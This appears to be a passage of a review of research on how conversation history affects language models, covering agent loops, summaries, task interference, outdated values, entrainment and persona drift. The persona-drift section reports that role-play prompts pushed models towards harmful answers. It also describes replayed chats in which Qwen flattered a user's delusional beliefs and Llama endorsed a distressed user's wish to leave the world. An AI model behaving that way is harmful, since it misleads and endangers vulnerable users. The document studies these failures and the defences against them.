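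Diagonal attention could still have a harmless cause. Agents often write every reply in the same format, so a model may attend to the same position in an earlier reply just to match the format. Wan and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the pattern causes failures. Li and colleagues found that, in Qwen3-14B, the amount of attention an earlier reply received didn't predict whether removing it would help or make no difference.

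The results of shortening the history are clearer. Wan and colleagues tested agents in eight environments, including a maze, an online shop, a simulated household and the word game Hangman. They compared keeping the full history with three ways of shortening it. A sliding window keeps the latest six rounds, where a round is a message from the environment and the agent's reply. Periodic clearing lets the history grow to twelve rounds and then deletes all but the latest round, so the average length is about the same as with the window. The third method clears on the same schedule but adds a summary of what it deletes. The table gives average scores out of 100.

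| Model | Full history | Sliding window | Clearing with summary | Clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 59.0 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 47.9 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

The trained versions learned from pairs of their own actions. At each step, the model chose one action with its full history and another with only the latest rounds. If the two differed and the history was long enough, the researchers kept the pair and marked the short-history action as better. They then carried out the long-history action, so that the model continued along the probably worse path and produced more situations to learn from. During training, the model saw only the short history and learned to prefer the short-history action.

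The method assumes that a shorter history usually leads to a better choice, so nobody had to judge whether an action was good. It worked well for Qwen3-8B, whose diagonal attention also fell by about 11 percent, but barely helped Llama-3.1-8B. Both models were trained and tested in the same eight environments, so it is unclear how far the benefit would transfer.

The aim should not be to keep as little history as possible, because Qwen3-8B with clearing scored 72.5 when the pairs favoured six rounds over a very long history, but 70.3 when they favoured one round over six.

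### A failed move in a maze

One of the maze experiments shows how bad moves can lead to more bad moves. Wan and colleagues started every episode from the same position but wrote the agent's first four moves. In one version, the moves followed the best route. In the other, the agent went right, left, right and left, ending up back where it started. The agent then had up to 60 steps to reach the goal.

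Suppose the agent continues the loop by going right. With a sliding window, its context now shows right, left, right, left, right, which makes another left likely. After a few more steps, the four planted moves have dropped out of the window, but the agent has replaced them with identical moves of its own, so the pattern can continue indefinitely. Agents that used a sliding window reached the goal in only 3.1 percent of 64 episodes with the planted loop.

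With clearing, the agent may go back and forth in the same way until its history reaches twelve rounds. The software then deletes all but the last round. The context now contains the agent's position, the goal, the nearby walls and a single move, which is too little to form a pattern. With the planted loop, agents that used clearing reached the goal in 32.8 percent of episodes. The rest failed because clearing removes the bad example without providing a better route.

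Clearing the history can also come too late. In one household task, an agent got an unexpected result, concluded that the task was impossible, and wrote "exit" repeatedly until the software cut its history. An agent with a six-round window was more likely to solve this task because it never had as long a record of giving up.

### Do summaries help because of what they contain?

Many agent systems replace a long history with a summary when it no longer fits in the context window. The results in the eight environments suggest that the benefit comes mainly from removing the history. The two clearing methods followed the same schedule and differed only in whether they included a summary. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.8 with the summary and 68.9 without it. The summary did affect scores in some environments, helping Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in Hangman but hurting GPT-4o-mini in the maze.

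A bad summary can also introduce errors. Wan and colleagues tested an agent on difficult web research questions and periodically deleted its whole history. The agent answered before the step limit in 63.7 percent of cases when it had a summary and 29.3 percent when it didn't, but only 37.4 percent of the early answers were right with a summary, compared with 56.0 percent without one. Overall scores were similar. In 15 failed cases that the researchers examined, two-thirds of the summaries presented something uncertain as definite, and nearly half left out dead ends. Keeping the latest six rounds alongside the summary raised the accuracy of early answers to 63.3 percent.

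Summaries did better in ordinary chats. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* kept the user's messages in full and reduced each of the model's replies to one sentence. A GPT-5 judge often preferred the resulting answers, which were about 25 percent shorter, to those written with the full history. This method preserves the user's facts and corrections word for word, so an error in a summary does less damage.

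### Guessing, imitation or length?

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the problem to premature answers. In coding and mathematics, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and the conversations may have differed in other ways. The model also failed in the correction experiment, where the user had given it a complete problem from the start, so premature answers can't explain every failure.

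Preventing premature guesses also helps. Chen and colleagues compared their anchor method with one that trains a model to hold back while information is missing. When a task arrived in pieces, Qwen2.5-7B originally scored 55 percent of what it scored with everything in one message. Training it to hold back raised this to 76 percent, and the anchor method raised it to 74 percent. Combining the anchor method with an instruction to hold back gave 77 percent, hardly more than either method alone. This is what we would expect if a premature guess hurts mainly because the model later builds on it.

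Length alone is a weaker explanation. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. But most of the split tasks fit within 8,000 tokens, which is short for these models. In the maze, the two sets of planted moves were equally long, yet agents did much worse after the loop. Li and colleagues' placeholders helped equally whether short or as long as the original replies.

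Another possibility is that models struggle to gather details scattered over several messages. To test this, Laban and colleagues ended some conversations with a message that listed all the details again. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, so scattering probably accounts for part of the loss. But GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it got the same list in a new conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the conversation before it. In the published version, Laban and colleagues (2026) specify that this message also told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, so even an explicit correction with a full restatement was less effective than starting a new conversation.

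Imitation fits these results best, but it can't explain all of them, because removing the model's earlier replies recovered only a seventh of the loss. The researchers suggest that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have said so far and then take the result to a new conversation, which addresses both problems.

### The cost of forgetting

GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history than with clearing in two of the eight environments. It scored 62.0 with full history and 54.5 with clearing in the household tasks, and 45.5 and 39.8 in the online shop. An agent searching a house needs to remember which cupboards it has already opened. Wan and colleagues also compared clearing with the six-round window on 50 household tasks, using Qwen3-8B. Clearing raised the success rate by at least 30 percentage points in nine of the tasks, which the researchers attribute to the longer memory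 it allows between deletions.

Removing or replacing earlier messages can also make answers worse in conversations. In Li and colleagues' experiment, replacing earlier replies lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average score by 0.149, although it helped the other four models. In the logged chats, 36 percent of users' messages made sense without any history, but deleting the history before every message still made answers much worse.

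Removing only the harmful replies would be better, but they are hard to identify in advance. When Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in failed conversations, 32 percent of the replacements helped, 11 percent hurt and the rest changed nothing. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to the effect of replacing it, so deleting the oldest replies first would not reliably remove the harmful ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes a classifier that decides before each answer whether to include the model's earlier replies. The classifier kept over 99 percent of the performance of the full history but still used 87 percent of the tokens.

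## What happens to old material when the subject changes?

In the dinner example, the woman mentioned her grandmother's lemon tart once, and the assistant brought it up again when she asked about parking. Unlike the rice for eight, the detail about the tart was still correct, but it had nothing to do with parking.

Researchers have found at least four ways that old material can affect later answers. A finished task can interfere with an unrelated one. The model can go back to an old value after the user has updated it, although some recent models can identify the current value of a single item after hundreds of updates. Mentioning a word in passing can make the model more likely to use it, and a stored fact about the user can change advice on unrelated subjects. Deciding how much influence is too much is harder, because a conversation is coherent only if earlier messages affect later ones.

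### Switching to a new task

In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave four models six exchanges of one task, all with correct answers, then asked a multiple-choice question in abstract algebra. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percent, compared with asking the same question with no history.

| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
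| Abstract algebra | +16.2 ± 5.5 | +0.3 ± 3.1 | −1.4 ± 14.9 | +32.9 ± 12.1 |
| Summarising news | −10.4 ± 11.3 | −7.6 ± 4.5 | −19.3 ± 1.2 | −22.6 ± 7.3 |
| Judging film reviews | +1.8 ± 3.8 | −9.2 ± 3.1 | −13.1 ± 4.6 | +12.2 ± 5.6 |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1 ± 11.9 | −7.6 ± 2.7 | −12.3 ± 4.4 | −8.5 ± 6.0 |

Most task switches lowered performance, though the uncertainty is large, and Mistral did better after film reviews. When the final task was judging a film review, no switch changed accuracy by more than about 5 percent. The length of the earlier answers and the difference between the two tasks explained little about which switches lowered performance.

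Gupta and colleagues also measured how much the history lowered the probability of the answer the two open models would have given without it. They took the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For Mistral, this averaged 3.13 after news summaries, so its original answer typically became about 23 times less likely, and 0.83 after film reviews, or about 2.3 times less likely. Accuracy can still rise when this happens, because the original answer may have been wrong.

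Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, ran a similar test with images. After five text-only exchanges, four models' scores on image tasks fell by 19 to 43 percent. When the switch was from images to text, scores fell by only 1 to 8 percent. The baseline in each case was a conversation whose earlier exchanges involved the same task, rather than one with no history.

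That choice of baseline matters because examples of the same task teach the model how to do it. In Gupta and colleagues' table, Mistral did 12 percent better after film reviews than with no history, but about 16 percent worse than after algebra examples, so whether the reviews count as help or interference depends on the baseline. Some of the large drops on image tasks may also reflect the loss of helpful examples, since answers to those tasks score better in a particular style that examples would teach. For someone who changes the subject, the comparison with no history is more useful because it corresponds to opening a new chat.

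### Noticing that the subject has changed

Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, joined unrelated conversations and asked ten models to judge at each user message whether the topic had changed, and to list any earlier messages that were still relevant. At a join, the correct list is empty. The over-carry rate is the share of joins at which a model listed any earlier messages.

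In question-and-answer dialogues, this rate was 88 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 45 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but under 1 percent for GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rate was higher in personal chats, at 100 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 31 percent for o3 and 11 percent for Claude. A phrase announcing the new topic lowered o3's rate to 18 percent. Personal chats may be a slightly unfair test because a model that assumes it is talking to one person throughout could reasonably treat a hobby mentioned earlier as relevant.

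A low carry-over rate isn't always a good sign. Phi-4 almost never carried anything over in the question-and-answer dialogues, but it was poor at recognising topic changes. All these models are now old. The test also only had them judge relevance, and did not check whether the irrelevant messages made their answers worse.

### When the user updates a value

In one example from *MemLens* (2026), a user switched their favourite dip from hummus to spinach artichoke dip, but a small model still answered "Hummus" when the user asked for their current favourite. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) points out that several memory benchmarks score an outdated answer the same as any other mistake, so their scores can't show how common outdated answers are.

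Older information can disrupt the recall of newer information, an effect psychologists call proactive interference. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for it with a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools". Each category received between 3 and 400 successive values, mixed in with updates to the other categories, and the model then had to give the latest value of each.

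Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of points. Going from 10 to 20 updates, for example, would lower accuracy about as much as going from 200 to 400. Wang and Sun cite research in which people's recall levels off instead. When there were few updates, the models' wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. As the number of updates grew, the wrong answers came from further back, and at the highest counts the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

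Text length doesn't explain the decline. In another version, Wang and Sun kept the length of the stream and the number of old values the same and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect with two categories but scored below 5 percent with 46. Accuracy therefore depends on how much the model has to track as well as on how much old material there is.

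Telling the models to forget earlier values barely helped. At 100 updates, it changed accuracy by less than 10 points, and the wrong answers clustered among values given just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got much better results by inserting a fake exchange, which consisted of a question about the current values, a made-up reply, and a new user message introducing the remaining updates. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it had done with 30 to 45 without the exchange. The models seem to have treated the earlier updates as a finished task, which would be a problem if the user still needed something from them.

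### Do current models still return old values?

Some recent models have solved the simplest version of this problem. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations in which one item changed 256 times before reaching its current value. GPT-4o answered at most 4 of 36 correctly, but got all 36 right when neutral text replaced the old values. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right in both versions.

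Chattaraj and Raj (2026) report worse results in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*. They tested 39 models, including GPT-5, on a task much like Wang and Sun's, and average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 percent with three values per category to 3 percent with 300. The most likely reason is that these models had to track 46 categories at once, whereas Guo and colleagues asked about one item. Old values made up only 56 percent of the errors. In another 42.5 percent, the model gave no value at all.

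The studies also disagree about whether model size matters and which old values models return by mistake. Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better, but Chattaraj and Raj found no significant link with size. Chattaraj and Raj suggest this is because they included more models that use only part of their network for each token, so total size overstates those models' capacity. They also found that when there were few updates, wrong answers tended to come from early in the sequence. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the most recent old value was an especially common wrong answer, so models don't always go back to the first thing they read.

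Guo and colleagues also gave models the much harder task of tracking parcels or software files through a log of 2,048 operations that moved them among 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named the item in a slot in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18, and the output limit cut off nine of its other answers. Both models got all 40 right when they received the final positions directly.

Thirteen of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier. This is weak evidence of perseveration, because after so many moves nearly every item will have been in nearly every slot. In one failure that the researchers traced, Opus followed the item backwards correctly through 210 moves and then misread one, and this calculation error led it to the old item.

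*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* reports a similar contrast in older models, which tracked budgets and stock over 100 turns. When the models saw the whole conversation, their accuracy dropped from roughly 60 percent to 10 percent in the first twenty turns, even though the questions did not get harder. Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state kept accuracy 52 to 59 points higher. The summary removed the old values, but it also meant the model didn't have to do the calculation, so this result can't separate the two causes either.

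### Why the old value wins

A model can give an old value while its activations still contain information about the current one. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the activations at the point where the model answers. When Qwen2.5-7B wrongly gave an old value, the classifier still assigned the current one an average probability of 85 percent. With randomly reassigned labels, that average was at most about 6 percent.

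*Lost with a Map* (2026) also found that both values were readable, each at the place where the user had mentioned it. But at the point of decision, its classifier did little better than chance at telling which value was current. Guo and colleagues' classifier succeeded, perhaps because their dialogues were more uniform.

The model seems to fail at selecting the current value, and attention is part of the problem. A current value can have the highest attention score and still receive less attention than many old values combined, like the three-sentence limit in the dinner example. That example was only arithmetic, but Guo and colleagues measured Qwen's attention to the current and old values. The old values' share was 19 percentage points higher when the model failed than when it answered correctly.

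They then raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. Accuracy rose from 42 to 89 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5 to 81 percent in Mistral-7B. This is better evidence that attention affects the answer than the correlation was. A simpler version of the intervention had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-14B, but restating the current value just before the question raised that model's accuracy from 41 to 99 percent.

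The position of the old value can also affect how often a model repeats it. Guo and colleagues added a sentence saying that a preference was an earlier choice and no longer current. When they moved this sentence closer to the question, Qwen2.5-7B's share of old answers rose from 15 to 37 percent. GPT-4o never gave the old value, wherever the sentence was placed. A late reminder that there are "no longer eight guests" could therefore make a small model more likely to answer "eight".

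### A mention can be enough

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a word becomes more likely simply because it appeared earlier in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. They gave GPT-2 XL and four Llama models a question with an incomplete answer, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and measured the probability of each next token. They then put a related fact (bananas are white), an unrelated fact (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or a random word (such as "Promotion") before the question.

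In every case, the token from the added text became more likely, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Unlike the copying by induction heads that helps sustain loops, this effect doesn't need the preceding word to appear again. Niu and colleagues attribute it to 3 to 10 percent of the attention heads. When they switched those heads off, the models answered much as they did without the added text.

These tokens started with probabilities of about one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. A hundredfold increase would raise a token that starts at one in 10,000 to 1 percent, so entrainment could explain an occasional mention of the lemon tart. It fits this example better than competition between repeated mentions does, because a single earlier mention is enough to cause entrainment. But Niu and colleagues placed the extra text directly before the question, so their results don't show how long the effect lasts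 in a conversation.

The meaning of the earlier text still makes a difference. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so "Japan is in Africa" promoted "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" promoted "Asia". Related text could also help the model find the expected answer. Llama-3.1-8B first continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russian being spoken in Russia, it favoured "Spanish".

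Ideas that the user has rejected can also affect a model's later answers. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models on tasks spread over several messages. A clarification that left the task unchanged lowered accuracy by an average of 4.4 points. A proposed change lowered it by 5.6 points if accepted and 8.1 if rejected, even though rejecting it left the original task in place. The rejected proposal lowered accuracy almost as much when everything was in a single message, so the text itself seems to matter more than the back-and-forth. In coding, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 still had at least 85 percent accuracy in every multi-message version.

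Chroma tested whether misleading sentences make it harder for a model to find an answer in a long document. The company sells search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of long inputs. The model had to find the best writing advice the document's narrator got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. Chroma then added up to four similar sentences that did not answer the question. Adding one lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further, especially in long documents.

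One of the four sentences gave advice that the narrator no longer believed, which makes it an old value. In the combination of texts that Chroma analysed most closely, two of the other sentences turned up most often in wrong answers, one giving the classmate's worst advice and the other giving advice from a high-school classmate. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often responded that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave confident wrong answers.

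Psychologists have described a related effect in people, called anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate towards it. Entrainment would make a model more likely to produce that exact number, but wouldn't by itself move its other estimates closer to it.

### Stored facts about the user

A memory feature can carry details about the user from one chat into later ones. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such details change a model's reasoning when they shouldn't. The researchers collected 422 questions with no single right answer, such as how to decline a gift from a former friend. Three annotators agreed that personal details such as the asker's age, job or disability were irrelevant to these questions.

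Each model answered every question twice, once on its own and once with a personal detail placed before it. Another model labelled each step of the written reasoning with one of 11 kinds of value, and the researchers compared the two sequences of labels. If the steps were labelled "legal risk, fairness, practicality" the first time and "legal risk, feelings, practicality" the second, one of the three labels differs, so the drift score is 0.33.

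One control added meaningless text, such as filler words and punctuation, which should produce little drift. It raised drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 11 percent, which was not statistically significant. The other control added major life events, such as a bereavement, which should produce a lot of drift, and it raised drift by 78 percent.

Personal details raised drift significantly in all four models. The effect size, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.75 to 0.98 in Qwen3-4B and 0.77 to 0.90 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.35 to 0.49 in GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average answer with a personal detail drifts further than 64 percent of baseline answers at a *d* of 0.35, and further than 84 percent at 0.98. Being transgender and having a disability were usually among the details with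 the largest effects.

A change in reasoning doesn't necessarily make it worse. The final answers were often still plausible, although Fang and colleagues say that human raters found them less helpful and less focused because of the detail.

The experiment also lacked a control using a meaningful sentence unrelated to the user, since the filler had no meaning and the life events were personal. Niu and colleagues' results suggest that such a sentence, like a fact about Ottawa, might shift the reasoning as well. Someone who mentions a disability right before a question usually does so for a reason, which a model could fairly take into account. A deployed memory system supplies such details without the user choosing to mention them, but the experiment used single questions and did not test such a system.

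### How much should earlier text count?

An assistant that ignored everything before the latest message would do well on most of these tests but would be useless for planning a dinner. An assistant should ignore the tart when the woman asks about parking but give it a lot of weight when she asks what to serve for dessert. A good test therefore has to check both that a model ignores old material when it is irrelevant and that it uses the same material when it is relevant.

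Comparing answers with and without the old material can check the first part. Chroma and the teams led by Gupta, Niu and Fang all do this, and Guo and colleagues also keep the conversation about the same length when they remove the old values. But the comparison reveals a fault only if the old material is irrelevant, which Fang and colleagues had people confirm for each question. Niu and colleagues' sentence about Russian also changed the answer, but it improved it.

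Chattaraj and Raj come closest to testing both parts, because they used the same lists to ask for either the latest value or the first. A model that discarded old values would always get the latest value right and fail to recall the first. All 39 models did better overall on the first value, with an average accuracy of 96 percent at 50 values per category and 25 percent at 300. The reasoning model o1 recalled the first value perfectly even at 300, but ranked 35th on the latest. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost equally good at both, so remembering the first value doesn't have to make a model worse at recalling the latest.

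Fang and colleagues removed every question to which the personal detail was relevant, so their experiment doesn't test whether a model uses the detail when it should. A model could score perfectly by ignoring a user's disability in a question about a gift, even if it would also ignore the disability when the user asks whether to rent a fourth-floor flat.

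## Why does a model's persona change while other habits persist?

In the dinner example, the assistant kept the number eight and the lemon tart too long but stopped following the three-sentence limit, which is a small case of persona drift. The persona that drifts can be one a developer assigns in the system prompt, such as a tutor who speaks only French, or the default helpful assistant that post-training gives every chat model.

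The usual explanation for persona change is that an instruction's share of the model's attention shrinks as the conversation gets longer. This seems to be part of the cause, at least in small models. But models also drift from their default persona when they have no system prompt, and recent models often break instructions that they can still repeat correctly.

### Two chatbots with different instructions

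*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported an early measurement of drift that most later studies cite. Its original title, *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, used "persona" loosely to mean anything specified in a system prompt.

Researchers had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under a different system prompt. One prompt might tell its copy to answer only in French, and the other might tell its copy to be joyful. The 100 prompts also covered characters, answer formats and facts to remember. To test the French speaker in a given round, the researchers replaced the other copy's message with a fixed question, such as what it does in London as a tourist. A program then estimated how likely the reply was to be in French.

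In 200 conversations with another copy of itself, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow the other copy's. It had never seen that prompt, only the other copy's messages, so it must have picked up the behaviour from them.

Li and colleagues suspected attention was the cause of persona drift. In one attention head of a smaller Llama model, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the share would have fallen smoothly with every new token, so the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation. The researchers point out that they only observed drift and falling attention occurring together, and they call the causal link a hypothesis.

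### How a prompt loses influence

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) calculates how a prompt's share of attention shrinks as the context grows, an effect the paper calls dilution. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a prompt of *P* tokens followed by *i* more tokens receives a share of *P*/(*P* + *i*). A 500-token prompt therefore receives half of the attention in a 1,000-token context and 1 percent in a 50,000-token one.

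Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, so Xiang also measured how quickly a prompt's effect fades. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and compared the model's activations over that text. Any difference had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to *t*^−α, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, making the text ten times longer leaves about a quarter of the difference. Pure dilution, with an exponent of 1, would leave a tenth.

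A prompt's influence can fade more slowly than dilution alone predicts because tokens just after the prompt absorb some of its information and pass it to later tokens. In untrained networks, this indirect path carried most of the influence that remained beyond the first layer. Training weakened this path, so the prompt's influence faded faster in trained models than in untrained ones. The influence of two unrelated prompts also faded at about the same rate as that of two prompts that differed by one word. If this holds for instructions, an unusual persona would start with more influence but lose it just as quickly.

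Under the theorem in the title, the difference must eventually shrink about as fast as 1/*t*, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the network meets certain conditions. In trained models this limit is informative only at lengths far beyond those Xiang measured, so it doesn't predict when a real persona will fade.

In the causal experiment, Xiang raised the attention score of each prompt token by the logarithm of the ratio of context length to prompt length. For a 500-token prompt in a 50,000-token context, this adds the logarithm of 100, so softmax multiplies each prompt token's weight relative to the other tokens by 100. In a head that spreads its attention evenly, the prompt's share would go from 1 percent back to about half.

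In the last layer of a model with 160 million parameters, boosting attention to the prompt lowered the decay exponent from 0.65 to 0.25, so the prompt's influence faded much more slowly. Boosting attention to an equally long passage just after the prompt lowered the exponent only to 0.53. Xiang concludes that dilution of attention is necessary for the model to forget the prompt. The test shows that attention to the prompt sustains its influence, but extra attention would probably strengthen a prompt whatever had weakened it, so the test doesn't establish that dilution is necessary.

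The full boost also made the model's predictions worse, raising perplexity by 16.1 percent. At half strength, the exponent was 0.48 and perplexity rose by only 2.6 percent. A version tuned to each attention head stopped the fading but raised perplexity by at least 140 percent. Perplexity rose partly because the text was unrelated to the prompt, so attention to the prompt interfered with prediction.

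A boost can also replace drift with something close to perseveration. Xiang told a small chat model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to answer only in French, and the half-strength boost raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31 to 94 percent. But in a larger version of the model, the boost also raised the share of outputs whose second half talked about the instruction, from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent. Much of this happened because the test forced the model to keep writing after it had finished its story. In eight-turn conversations, the boost didn't increase such talk in the later turns. It seemed to help the model stay in French, but with only 32 conversations per condition, this could be due to chance. A constant boost worked about as well as one that grew with the context.

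Some habits lasted without any boost. After a model had written 512 tokens freely, a classifier could no longer identify the prompt's wording or genre from the latest text, but it could still identify the prompt's language more than 80 percent of the time. The prompt's language faded from the activations about as fast as a single changed word did. It persisted in the text because the model had been writing in that language, and each sentence in French, for example, made another one likely. Some texts switched language partway through, and the new language could then persist in the same way.

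Xiang measured these exponents in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants. Post-training might make a model give its system prompt more weight, and nobody has measured the exponents in a large commercial model.

### Finding the default persona

Assistants can drift without a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the default persona in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants and tutors to ghosts and prophets. For each character, they collected 1,200 answers using five system prompts and 240 questions, kept the answers in which the model took on the role, and averaged the activations. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself.

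The Assistant Axis is a direction in a model's activation space, calculated as the average activation for its ordinary answers minus the average for its answers in character. A model's position along the axis measures how much its activations resemble those of the default assistant. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be someone else. Qwen, for instance, gave itself a human name and years of work experience. This is evidence that the direction affects the persona and doesn't just correlate with it.

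Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The tested models had no system prompt. They stayed close to their default assistant persona in coding and writing but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept them close to that persona, while personal disclosures and demands to describe their inner experience moved them away.

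Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. If a persona had simple inertia, the opposite should be true, because each reply would start from the position of the previous one and the latest message would only push it a little further.

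The model therefore seems to respond mostly to the user's latest message. These figures may still understate the effect of history, because the user's messages depended on the conversation so far. A user might write a distressed message at turn 12 only because of the 11 exchanges before it. The researchers also didn't test how much including the model's previous position would improve the prediction.

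One case study shows how quickly a model can return to its default persona. A user told Qwen to play a broker who helped with insider trading, which immediately moved it far from that default. After several requests for ordinary explanations, Qwen had drifted back, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. The default persona behaves a little like an attractor state here, because the model returns to it when the conversation turns to ordinary topics.

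Drift matters for safety because a model that has left its default persona is more likely to answer harmful questions. Lu and colleagues had models play a role while answering an unrelated question, then asked something harmful. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for only 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

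### Limiting drift inside the network

Activation capping prevents the model from moving too far from the assistant end while it writes. At each token, the software applies the following rule in several neighbouring layers:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activations, *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If *v* has length one, τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2*v* and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. The rule doesn't change anything unrelated to the axis.

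Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their recorded answers, which was close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. That figure comes from prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, and the researchers chose the best settings using the same tests. It doesn't measure how much capping would reduce harm in conversations that drift on their own.

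The researchers replayed a few conversations with the same user messages and capping switched on. In one, the user had come to believe they were discovering a new kind of AI mind, and their family was worried. Qwen originally called the user a pioneer, but with capping it was more cautious about the claims and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, a distressed user told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind. The original reply endorsed this, whereas the capped model treated the message as a sign of serious distress. Replaying fixed messages makes the two versions easy to compare, but a real user might have written something different after the first capped reply.

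### Does drift occur in coding sessions?

Lu and colleagues found little drift in conversations about code, but Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, reported drift in much longer coding sessions with a model working as an agent. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. Another model scored the answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched a typical assistant's manner, so saying it has no preferences scores high and enthusiastically picking Python scores low.

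The main comparison tested models at 12 places in a session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. As a control, the same models answered after meaningless filler text of the same length. Seventeen of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.83 points and Claude Opus 4.1 lost none, so a model's developer didn't predict the result, and neither did whether the model was trained to reason at length.

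Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. When Ding and colleagues extended the study to 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had already drifted at the first measurement and drifted slightly less later. Compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, didn't reliably reset the persona. Across 169 compactions, the average gap between the filler and the real session changed by only −0.03 points.

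The size of the effect in the larger study is uncertain. One judge model's scores gave an average of 0.165 points, but scores from five judges differed even on the effect's direction, and their combined estimate was about 1 percent of the scale. The scores were more consistent on which models drifted more. A later extension suggests that the problem persists in some newer models, since Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points while GPT-6 barely drifted.

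Ding and colleagues also tried restating the instructions in an exchange of about 78 tokens. This brought nearly every model close to the maximum score, including models that hadn't drifted. That is unsurprising, because the reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and one of the questions asked what code it found most beautiful. On separate formatting tasks, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of the persona helped just as much. The reminder therefore seems to work as a general reset rather than a specific cure for drift.

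The findings of Ding and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues partly because the two teams measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model answered coding questions, which tend to keep it near its default. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask a personal question, which tends to move the model away from its default. Their models also rarely stopped identifying themselves as AI systems, and their answers to questions such as "Who are you?" hardly changed, though their tone and stated preferences did. A model could become chattier and more opinionated without moving far along the Assistant Axis.

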